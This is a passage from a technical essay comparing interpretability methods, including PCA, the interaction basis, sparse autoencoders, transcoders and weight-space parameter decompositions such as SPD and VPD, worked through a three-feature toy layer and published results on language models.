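Suppose the layer has a third coordinate that is 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the rest, regardless of which feature is active. The next layer gives it a weight of zero. This coordinate has a variance of 9, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two when the features are equally common. PCA therefore ranks it first, with 90 percent of the total variance.

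The dictionary has to reconstruct the coordinate too, since leaving it out would add 9 to the squared error. One exact solution uses the three feature atoms plus two opposite atoms for the coordinate. Each vector then needs two latents, of sizes 1 and 3, for an L1 norm of 4. But a dictionary with six atoms can have one for each combination of feature and sign. Each vector then needs only one latent, of size √10 (about 3.16), so the sparse coding objective favors this solution.

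These six atoms describe the features poorly. Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with its feature's direction and 0.95 with the ignored coordinate. Two atoms also represent A, and which one is active depends on a sign that has no effect on the output. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises this as a general objection to decomposing activations in isolation.

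The interaction basis correctly drops the third coordinate, as Bushnaq and colleagues intended, because the gradient along it is always zero. This leaves the original plane, in which the interaction basis still has no preferred axes. A sparse dictionary trained on the two remaining coordinates would recover the directions *a*, *b* and *c*.

PCA's ranking also depends on the units. Dividing the ignored coordinate by 10 would move it from first to last, but the interaction basis would still drop it.

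The same differences apply to larger networks:

| | PCA | Interaction basis | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most one per dimension | At most one per dimension | Any number the researcher chooses |
| Uniqueness | Unique up to sign, unless variances tie | Unique up to sign, unless importances tie | Unique only under conditions on sparsity and variety; in practice, varies with the random seed |
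| Data used | Average products of activations | Average products of activations and of gradients | Individual activation vectors |
| Downstream effect | Ignored | Determines the ranking and which directions to drop | Ignored by the standard objective |
| Change of coordinates | Can change the axes and their order | No effect, except on signs | Changes how much each error and latent counts |
| Cost | Low: one pass over the activations | Also needs gradients: about 24 GPU-hours for the local version on GPT-2 small | A training run for each size and seed, from a few GPU-hours upward |
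| Typical failure | Keeps large directions that nothing uses | Mixes features when they are equally important or outnumber the dimensions | Splits, merges or absorbs features |

### Few effective weights and many features

A reader responding to the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues saw a tension between few effective parameters and superposition, and called the required relationship to the data "quite special (and potentially fragile)".

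The three-feature layer has both properties. The next layer applies six weights to it, two for each neuron. A's neuron is on only for the vector *a*, so its weights can change from (1, 0) to (1, *t*) for any *t* between −0.57 and 0.57 without changing its output. The weighted sum for *a* is still 1, and the sums for *b* and *c* are still negative, so the ReLU turns them into zero. The other two neurons have the same kind of freedom, so three of the six combinations of weights are free. This leaves three effective parameters for three features in two dimensions.

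The factored Hessian used to derive the interaction basis shows none of this freedom. *G* has two eigenvalues of 1/2, and the matrix of gradients at the neurons, *K*, has three of 1/3. Their products give all six combinations of weights a curvature of 1/6, but the true curvature is 1/3 for three combinations and zero for the others. Factoring loses the information that A's neuron is on only when the activation is *a*. This illustrates why Bushnaq and colleagues thought that avoiding the independence assumptions might require an overcomplete basis.

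The effective parameter count depends on the data. If every pair of features also occurs, A's neuron is on for *a*, *a* + *b* and *a* + *c*. These vectors span the plane, so both of the neuron's weights now matter, and the count rises from three to six.

Rare pairs make less difference. If pairs make up 1 percent of the inputs, the curvature along the previously free directions is 0.005, compared with about 0.33 along the others. At a coarse tolerance, those directions could still count as free. But a network trained only on single features could behave differently when it first receives a pair. With *t* = 0.5, for example, A's neuron reads 0.93 for *a* + *b* instead of 0.5. Weight decay reduces this risk because the shortest weight vector that reads *a* correctly has *t* = 0.

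Comparing trained networks shows how many effective parameters an additional feature uses. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied networks with six features and two hidden dimensions, where only one feature is active at a time. One solution stores five features as a regular pentagon, and another stores all six as a hexagon. The table gives each solution's learning coefficient, which is half its effective parameter count.

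| Solution | Learning coefficient | Effective parameters, out of 18 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 14 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 17 | 0.048 |

Storing the sixth feature fixes three more parameters, two for its direction and one for its offset. The only remaining freedom is to rotate the whole hexagon. Superposition therefore reduces the network's degeneracy, but it also lowers the loss.

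As a Bayesian learner sees more examples, the more probable solution shifts from the simpler one to the one with the lower loss. Chen and colleagues found a similar order in ordinary training, where networks moved in sudden steps from simple, high-loss solutions to more complex, low-loss ones. A preference for degeneracy can therefore delay superposition without preventing it.

These results concern storing features, and computing with them can be more demanding. According to Shi and colleagues, for certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

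The weights are also more degenerate on a single input than over the whole dataset. In the example, three of the six combinations of weights affect the output over the whole dataset, but only one does when only A is active. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also distinguishes directions that are free (changing the weights along them doesn't affect the output) on all the data from those that are free on only part of it. A layer can therefore use many combinations of weights overall but very few on any one input, much as a sparse dictionary has many elements but only a few are active at once.

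### When a basis is enough

If a layer has no more features than dimensions and the feature directions are linearly independent, some basis gives each feature its own coordinate. PCA and the interaction basis may still fail to find that basis. Suppose only A and B occur in the three-feature layer, equally often and never together. The directions *a* and *b* then form a basis, but both methods return the directions of *a* − *b* and *a* + *b*.

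Training a dictionary with only two atoms and an offset of zero would yield *a* and *b*, because they lower the average L1 norm from 1.37 to 1. This improvement comes entirely from the sparsity penalty, since the dictionary has no more directions than the basis.

A basis also suffices when features are so dense that the network doesn't use superposition, as in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on dense features. An overcomplete dictionary then has no additional features to find.

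Some tasks don't require individual features. In the example with the ignored coordinate, the interaction basis finds the correct plane, even though its axes within that plane are arbitrary. Knowing the plane is enough to compress the layer or to avoid disturbing what the next layer uses, but not to tell whether A is active.

Even when features outnumber dimensions, it may be possible to read them without searching for a sparse code. Shi and colleagues report that one linear map can recover every combination of active features if the layer's width is nearly quadratic in the number active at once. Sparse optimization can succeed with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. For 40 active features, ignoring constants and logarithms, these widths are about 1,600 dimensions for the linear map and 40 for sparse optimization. Linear readings could therefore suit a wide layer with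 few active features, but they would require one reading per feature, more than a basis provides.

Language models probably don't meet the conditions for a basis of features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they show strong superposition and quantitatively agree with a toy model in which the loss from imperfect representation falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. This agreement is indirect evidence, since other mechanisms could produce the same scaling.

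The failure of the interaction basis on language models is also evidence that their representations are sparse and overcomplete, though it has other possible explanations. In the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, a reader suggested that gradients might miss connections through a saturated softmax, where the inputs are so far apart that small changes to them hardly affect the output. Someone replied that results were similar when the gradients covered a whole path from a baseline instead of a single point. Their best guess was that sparse, overcomplete representations "really are a thing".

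## Dictionaries trained on downstream effects and gradients

In the three-feature example, the interaction basis could drop the ignored coordinate, but only the sparse dictionary could find the features in the remaining plane. Several methods are designed to do both by keeping an overcomplete dictionary and changing its objective. Some change the training loss or the rule that selects latents, and others train the dictionary to predict a layer's output rather than reconstruct its input.

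### Matching the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, drop the reconstruction error entirely. During training, they replace a layer's activation vector with the autoencoder's output and run the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed. The loss is

KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + φ‖*z*‖₁

where *y* and *ŷ* are the model's original and new probabilities for the next token, and φ sets the strength of the L1 penalty.

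In the three-feature example, if we treat the next layer as the output, this loss does not penalize errors in the ignored coordinate. The atoms *a*, *b* and *c* are then enough, and the L1 norm falls from 3.16 to 1. But the loss also constrains the atoms' directions less. The next layer gives the same output for *a* as for any vector (1, *t*) with *t* between −0.57 and 0.57, so an atom up to 30 degrees away from *a* matches the output equally well. Only the L1 penalty favors *a*, because a tilted atom needs a larger latent.

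In a deeper network, the substituted vector could also lead to the right prediction by a different route, for example through neurons that the model doesn't normally use on that input. Braun and colleagues found signs of this. Activations in later layers differed much more from the originals with the end-to-end autoencoder than with a standard one. They therefore trained a third version, which adds the squared error at every later layer to the training loss, but not the error at the autoencoder's own layer. In the last layers, its errors were about as small as the standard version's.

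The table compares three autoencoders for the middle of GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 atoms, that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Version | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The new versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard version, but giving the standard version a larger dictionary or twice the data did not close the gap. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the new versions train on nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. The third version is more convincing because it needs about half as many active latents as the standard version while keeping the later activations similar. At similar increases in loss, its latents also had better automated descriptions in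 two of the three layers tested, with no significant difference in the third.

### Selecting latents by gradient

A cheaper option is to keep the reconstruction error and change which latents may contribute to it. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the effect of changing an activation vector by a fixed amount can vary by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on the direction. Their gradient-aware autoencoder is a TopK autoencoder that ranks latents by

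*zᵢ* + β*zᵢ*|*dᵢ* · *g*|

where *zᵢ* is the latent's reading, *dᵢ* is its atom, *g* is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation vector, and β is a setting. The last term estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off.

Suppose two latents have readings of 3 and 1, and gradients along their atoms of 0.01 and 0.5. Ordinary TopK ranks the first latent higher. With β = 10, the scores are 3.3 and 6, so the second ranks higher. The selected latents keep their ordinary values, and the dictionary must learn to rebuild the vector from atoms that affect the output.

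On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this design reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and raised the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34 percent of its latents were dead, compared with 43 percent for TopK and 29 percent for an end-to-end autoencoder. In steering tests, adding a latent's atom raised the probability of the tokens it pointed toward, on average, more than five times as much as with TopK. The strongest latents in the two dictionaries were about equally effective, so the difference came mostly from this design having fewer latents with no effect.

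This steering test compares the atom directly with the model's output vocabulary, so it understates the effect of a latent that acts mainly through later layers. The ranking also makes codes harder to compute, because it requires a backward pass and, since the gradient depends on the token that actually comes next, some of the text that follows.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar product of latent and gradient, but applies it after each round of training. It takes the absolute value of the product on many tokens and scores each latent by the 99th percentile of these values, which favors latents that matter a lot on some tokens over those that matter a little on many. It then keeps the smallest group of latents with 90 percent of the total score for the next round. If four latents score 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, it keeps the first two.

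The final core consists of the latents selected in both of the last two rounds. New dictionaries built around this core improved several *SAEBench* scores on Gemma-2-2B. In the main comparison, however, the core latents do not count toward the limit on active latents, so the new dictionaries can use more latents per token than the dictionaries they are compared with.

### Sparse connections between latents

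Even if every latent affects the output, its effects may spread over thousands of latents in the next layer. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, try to prevent this. They train two TopK autoencoders together, one on the input *x* of an MLP and one on its output *y*, with the loss

‖*x* − *x′*‖² + ‖*y* − *y′*‖² + (λ/*k*²) Σᵢⱼ |*Jᵢⱼ*|

Here *k* is the number of active latents in each code, and *Jᵢⱼ* is the derivative of output latent *i* with respect to input latent *j*, taken through the first decoder, the MLP and the second encoder.

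With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But inactive latents have derivatives of zero, so with *k* = 32 only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues compute these with three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard autoencoder, so the penalty added about 10 percent to the time needed to train two.

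On Pythia-410M, the penalty made large derivatives much rarer and reconstruction slightly worse, while the latents' interpretability scores stayed about the same. Farnik and colleagues checked whether the L1 penalty had produced this result just by shrinking every derivative. They found that the largest derivatives stayed about the same size while the total fell, as one would expect if the connections had become sparser.

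Derivatives describe only small changes, but here they also predicted larger ones. In a sample of 10,000 pairs of latents, 88 percent had a linear relationship and another 10 percent had one that was linear above a threshold. The Jacobians were also sparser for trained networks than for random ones, and the penalty widened this difference. Automated labels can be too similar for trained and random networks to tell them apart.

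Farnik and colleagues seek sparse interactions between layers, which is also the aim of LIB. LIB uses average products of derivatives, whereas Farnik and colleagues penalize the derivatives' absolute values on each input (an L1 penalty). Suppose two input latents each affect one output latent, with a derivative of 1. The absolute values add up to 2. Rotating the output coordinates by 45 degrees gives four derivatives of size 0.71, which add up to 2.83. The sum of the squares is 2 in both cases, so only the L1 penalty favors the simpler connections.

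LIB is better at dropping unused directions. The Jacobian autoencoder must reconstruct the whole input, and its penalty can favor mixing a feature with something irrelevant. In the example with the ignored coordinate, the derivative of A's neuron with respect to the latent of a separate atom for A is 1. For the atom that combines A with the ignored coordinate, the derivative is only 0.32 because the latent is larger, so the penalty favors the mixed atoms.

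The method also covers one MLP at a time, whereas LIB works through the whole network. Some of the connections the method finds explain little on their own. For example, in one of the strongest pairs in Pythia-410M, both latents were active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the rest of the contraction.

### What sparse dependencies can identify

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to penalize connections instead of codes. It assumes that hidden factors *Z* produce observed variables *X* through an unknown nonlinear function, *X* = *g*(*Z*). Factor *j* influences variable *i* if the corresponding entry of the Jacobian of *g* is nonzero for at least one value of *Z*.

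Suppose a fitted model reproduces the distribution of *X* and has no more of these dependencies than the true process. Under the theorem's assumptions, it then recovers which variables depend on which factors, up to the order of the factors. For any two groups of variables, it also separates the factors that influence both from those that influence only one.

Recovering each factor individually requires the variables to depend on sufficiently different sets of factors. If three variables depend on factors 1 and 2, factors 2 and 3, and factors 1 and 3, each pair of variables shares exactly one factor, which is enough to isolate all three factors up to their order and a smooth rescaling of each. If every variable depended on every factor, the factors could not be told apart. The factors themselves need not be sparse, and the true dependencies can be fairly dense as long as they differ.

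The assumptions fit language models poorly. The function *g* must be smooth and one-to-one, which is impossible if there are more factors than observed variables. The factors must also have a positive probability density everywhere, which rules out features that are exactly zero on most inputs or that occur only when a broader feature does. The theorems therefore justify a nonlinear change of basis more directly than an overcomplete dictionary.

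Zheng and colleagues tested the two kinds of penalty on three image generators, using three datasets with known factors such as shape and color. The penalty on dependencies scored higher than the penalty on latents in 17 of 18 comparisons. For one generator and dataset, the score was 0.60 with neither penalty, 0.44 with the penalty on latents and 0.64 with the penalty on dependencies. Many of the other differences were smaller than the variation between the three random seeds.

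### Predicting a layer's output

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output *y* from the MLP's input *x*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because an autoencoder's latents are hard to trace through an MLP. A typical latent involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

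A transcoder replaces all of them with a few active latents. The direct contribution of an earlier latent *i* to the reading of a later latent *j* is

*zᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*)

where *dᵢ* is the earlier latent's output direction and *eⱼ* is the later latent's encoder row. Only the first factor depends on the input. If *zᵢ* is 2 and the fixed product is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6.

In the three-feature example, a transcoder with encoder rows *a*, *b* and *c* reproduces the next layer exactly. It needs no latent for the ignored coordinate, because the next layer's output doesn't depend on it. But a transcoder still has to predict all of the MLP's output, including any part that later layers ignore.

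Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders. Later work found higher interpretability scores on average, according to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), but sometimes less accurate reconstruction. Adding a linear path from input to output solved that problem. The resulting skip transcoder computes

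*y′* = W_dec *z* + W_skip *x* + b_dec

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends this design over autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The extra matrix is a dense component alongside the dictionary, similar to the one Engels and colleagues suggested for autoencoders. The latents don't describe what this matrix does, so some of the improvement in accuracy comes from a part of the layer that is still unexplained.

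### Latents that write to several layers

When several layers repeat a step, separate transcoders produce long chains of similar latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer *l* is therefore a sum over all layers *m* up to *l*:

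*y′ₗ* = Σ *W*ₘ→ₗ *zₘ*

For an 18-layer language model, they trained a version with 10 million latents, of which 88 were active per token on average. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns and normalization from the original run and correct the remaining errors by adding the missing part of each MLP output. Barez and colleagues explain that the replacement can then match the original activations on that prompt exactly. The researchers use it to draw the same kind of graph as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. In another, 61 percent of the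 influence on the output traced back to the input tokens rather than to the corrections, compared with 37 percent.

A replacement model can match the original exactly on one prompt and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also describe a prompt on which separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers. The cross-layer transcoder didn't show this interaction, so it would be unfaithful if the original model works that way.

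The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts. Suppose one layer computes *P* and the next turns *P* into *Q*. Separate transcoders need two active latents, but a single cross-layer latent can write *P* at the first layer and *Q* at the second, so the step from *P* to *Q* disappears from the graph. In Ameisen and colleagues' loss, the penalty for a weakly active latent is roughly proportional to its value times the length of its output directions joined into one vector. If all values and output directions have size 1, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41) for the shared latent and 2 in total for the separate ones. This is the same saving as in absorption.

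*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of yes-or-no logic, where the true steps are known. The cross-layer transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. The paper also presents preliminary evidence from language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied very different explanations of the same behavior.

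### Earlier failures under the new objectives

Absorption remains possible with all of these methods, because an absorbed dictionary can still give the right outputs with fewer active latents or smaller activations. The Jacobian penalty can even encourage absorption. If an MLP passes a parent and a child feature through unchanged, separate latents have two connections of strength 1 on child inputs, while absorbed latents have only one. Tang and colleagues include transcoders in their theory and find the same sticking points and ambiguous solutions as for autoencoders.

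Splitting seems to decrease with end-to-end training. Braun and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbor in the dictionary was 0.17 lower for the end-to-end version than for the standard one, and 0.04 lower for the version with later layers. This evidence is indirect, since nearby atoms can also represent different features.

Pure end-to-end training reduced agreement between random seeds, as one might expect if many sets of atoms produce the same outputs. Adding the later layers restored it to about the standard level. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on transcoders, using pairs trained with different seeds on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 latents per transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, but with 1 million, only 22,000 did.

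Many of the latents that recurred were close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. Across 13 public transcoders, such latents were a minority of the dictionary but often made up about half of all activity in late layers. They also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 both with all latents and with only the neuron-like ones, but 0.05 with only the others.

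Neurons may be a better starting point than earlier comparisons suggested. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed a model that keeps only strongly active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the kept neurons. The corrected version matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Part of what a transcoder learns to reduce its squared error therefore seems to matter little to the model's predictions.

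Neurons did worse than transcoder latents at detecting specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the text that most strongly activated each detector contained the phrase. It did for 76 percent of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. Neurons were also harder to interpret than latents at weaker activations. A transcoder can therefore separate meanings that a neuron mixes, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these additional latents.

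## Sparse decomposition of weights instead of activations

A transcoder predicts what a layer computes, but its weights differ from the layer's. Goodfire similarly objects that dictionary learning in general uses a layer's inputs and outputs but treats the parameters between them as a black box. The interaction basis started from the weights, but it averaged over all inputs and allowed no more directions than dimensions. Several methods published since 2025 also start from the weights but remove both restrictions. They look for a large set of directions in weight space, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

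### A dictionary of gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, apply sparse coding to gradients with respect to the weights. They can't use the behavioral loss for this, because its gradient at the trained weights is zero on every input. Instead, they measure how far the output for one input is from the output for another, randomly chosen input. Weights that play no part in computing the first output have a gradient of zero. The method, L3D, repeats five steps:

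1. Pair each input in a batch with a random reference input, and compute the gradient of the difference between their outputs.
2. Multiply each gradient by a learned matrix, which gives one number per candidate direction.
3. Keep the numbers with the largest absolute values in the batch, for example the top 10 percent, and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the result by a second learned matrix, whose columns are directions in weight space, to rebuild the gradient.
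5. Update both matrices to reduce the error, then rescale the columns to length one.

This is much like a BatchTopK autoencoder, except that it uses gradients instead of activation vectors. A direction in weight space has as many entries as the network has weights, so Chrisman and colleagues save memory by allowing only low-rank directions.

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. Each of the five directions L3D learned contained the weights that encode and decode one feature, and the encoding directions were almost parallel to the network's own. Moving the weights along one of the five learned directions mainly changed the output for that direction's feature, and moving them far enough switched the feature off. The reconstruction error was 19 percent. They attribute this error to interference between features that are active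 together, and expect it to be smaller in networks with more dimensions.

The interaction basis could have returned at most two directions for this hidden layer. But this network is an easy case for L3D, because each weight serves only one feature and the researchers set L3D to find exactly five directions. They also built toy networks whose computations share weights, and report preliminary results on a transformer and an image network.

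L3D's directions describe how small changes to the weights affect the output, but they are not parts of the network and do not sum to its weights.

### Pieces that add up to the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's trained weights into parameter components. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, and the components must sum to the original weights. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, then runs the network with only the *k* most important components. Training pushes the output of this reduced network toward that of the original, and a further penalty keeps each component's matrices low in rank.

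*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out three problems with APD. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. APD finds the right components in toy networks only for a narrow range of settings, including *k*, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), an alternative to APD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece *uvᵀ* reads the activation vector along a direction *v* and writes the result along a direction *u*. For a matrix from 768 activations to 3,072 neurons, storing a piece takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for a full-size matrix. SPD also replaces APD's gradient estimates with a learned prediction of how far each piece can be removed on a given input, and checks this prediction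 by removing random amounts. The sparsity penalty applies to the predicted importance of a piece, so it doesn't shrink the piece itself. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in the toy networks used to test APD and in two harder ones.

The three-feature layer shows what this objective favors. The weights into the next layer form a matrix with three rows, *a*, *b* and *c*, one per neuron. The matrix has rank two, so an SVD gives two pieces. With pieces along the horizontal and vertical axes, *a* needs one piece while *b* and *c* each need both, an average of 1.67 pieces per row.

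With one piece per neuron, each input needs only one piece. On the vector *a*, the pieces for B and C both give −0.5, and shrinking them toward zero never makes them positive, so the ReLU always returns zero. The objective therefore favors an overcomplete description, with three pieces for a matrix of rank two. No piece is needed for the ignored coordinate, so in this small case the method combines the strengths of the interaction basis and the dictionary.

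### Masks and removal in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend SPD to a full language model. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *u*_c *v*_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the sum is exact by definition.

For every token, an importance function gives each piece a number *g* between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 has to stay. A piece with *g* = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To test this, the program multiplies each piece by a mask

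*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. With *r* = 0.3, the mask is 0.3 for a piece with an importance of 0, 0.65 for an importance of 0.5, and 1 for an importance of 1. Δ always has an importance of 0, so it must be removable too.

The unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Removing them all at once would be an easier test, but two pieces with opposite effects could pass it even though removing either one alone would change the output. A decomposition could also pass by using a separate piece for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and counts as unimportant on all others. This would reproduce the training data perfectly without explaining anything about the network. Such a decomposition fails the stricter test because its pieces interfere with one another when they are partly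 on.

The same requirement works against splitting. Suppose the network's output is the two coordinates of the three-feature vector. A dictionary trained on the activations would still find *a*, *b* and *c*. The weights could be split to match, with three pieces that read and write along these directions and the remainder left to Δ. With only the matching piece on, the output would be right. But if the piece for *b* is also on when the vector is *a*, it adds (0.25, −0.43), and the output becomes (1.25, −0.43) instead of (1, 0). VPD therefore has to use two pieces here, although at least one of the three inputs then needs both. Unlike the activations in this layer, the weights distinguish a network that treats the three features separately from one that only passes them on.

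### The five losses

VPD trains the pieces and the importance function together on five losses.

| Loss | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | Difference from the original output when *r* is random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial masks | The same difference when an optimizer chooses *r* to make it large | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of all importances, each raised to a power *p* | 0.0002 |
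| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The first two losses measure the difference as a KL divergence. The power *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the importance loss increasingly resemble a count of the needed pieces.

The frequency loss is new in VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when the reading was positive and the other when it was negative. If a piece's importances in a batch add up to *s*, its importance loss is *s* and its frequency loss is *s* log₂(1 + *s*). If two computations each use a piece on three tokens, *s* is 6 and the frequency loss is 16.8. Splitting the piece in two, with one for each computation, lowers the total frequency loss to 12 and leaves the total importance loss at 6. VPD therefore also favors narrower pieces,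 and only the masks limit splitting.

VPD's other main addition is an adversarial loss. A decomposition trained only on random masks, which test average cases, can fail badly under particular combinations. For each batch, VPD takes three steps of gradient ascent on *r* to make the output worse, and carries the resulting masks over to the next batch.

### A decomposed language model

The test model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices, with about 28 million weights, into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important for each token. The table gives the model's loss on new text with different sets of pieces left on and Δ left out in every case.

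| What stays on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its pretraining compute, so the needed pieces alone omit much of what it learned. However, this result covers all the attention and MLP matrices at once, whereas most dictionary results come from replacing one layer.

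VPD can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, but it mostly didn't do so for this model. An SVD of all 24 matrices would give up to 18,432 pieces, nearly twice as many as VPD used. In the second attention layer, the query matrix had 15 pieces in use and the key matrix had 48, each in 768 dimensions. Individual MLP matrices may still have more pieces than dimensions. As in the 2023 labeling comparison, sparse use seems to matter more here than the number of directions.

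Many pieces had clear roles. For example, one key piece in the second layer was active on the word "it", and one query piece was active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most attention pieces were spread across several heads, which is useful because dictionaries have had difficulty with computations shared across heads.

The researchers also traced single predictions. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from the later MLPs lowered this to 0.046. The smallest set they found that still predicted the bracket with all other pieces off had only 14 pieces. That set failed completely when an adversary could turn the other pieces partly on, and the set that still worked under this test was much larger. Short explanations of a prediction may therefore hold only when all other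 pieces are completely off.

Bushnaq and colleagues also chose a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons and changed its write direction by hand, so that the model completed them as surprised faces. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, while one trained on 10 had fewer on nearby tokens but more elsewhere. The researchers call this emoticon example cherry-picked, and it mainly shows that a person can predict what changing a piece will do.

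These explanations still have two gaps. First, the graphs show how strongly one piece affects another but not how pieces combine inside the neurons, so nobody could compute the model's output from them. Second, the importance function is hard to interpret. It is an eight-layer transformer that takes activations from the whole model as input, including those at later tokens. Based on its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

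### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the loss less at a given level of sparsity, under all three ways of counting active elements. But VPD trains on the model's output, while the transcoders had trained on each layer's activations.

They therefore trained new transcoders on the output as well, and VPD's advantage disappeared. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23 under the conditions they were trained on, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

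The transcoders did much worse under conditions that differed from their training. Some had trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations. When they instead received activations containing errors from earlier layers, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what each MLP does.

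This is good evidence that VPD is stable, but some of that stability may come from how it was trained. Random masks exposed VPD to many kinds of disturbance during training, while each transcoder was trained under one condition. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. A transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions would be a fairer comparison.

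The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. In the test, a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate a given piece or latent. Ignoring importances below 0.1 made VPD do much better on this test and had little effect on the decomposed model's loss.

### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

To test for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with between half and four times the original number of pieces. By a stricter count, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. In transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. An earlier sign of splitting in SPD largely disappeared after the researchers stopped masks from becoming negative.

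They also compared write directions across sizes and found that 57 percent of latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of VPD's pieces. This second result is weaker than it looks, because VPD's pieces have few close matches in other runs of any size.

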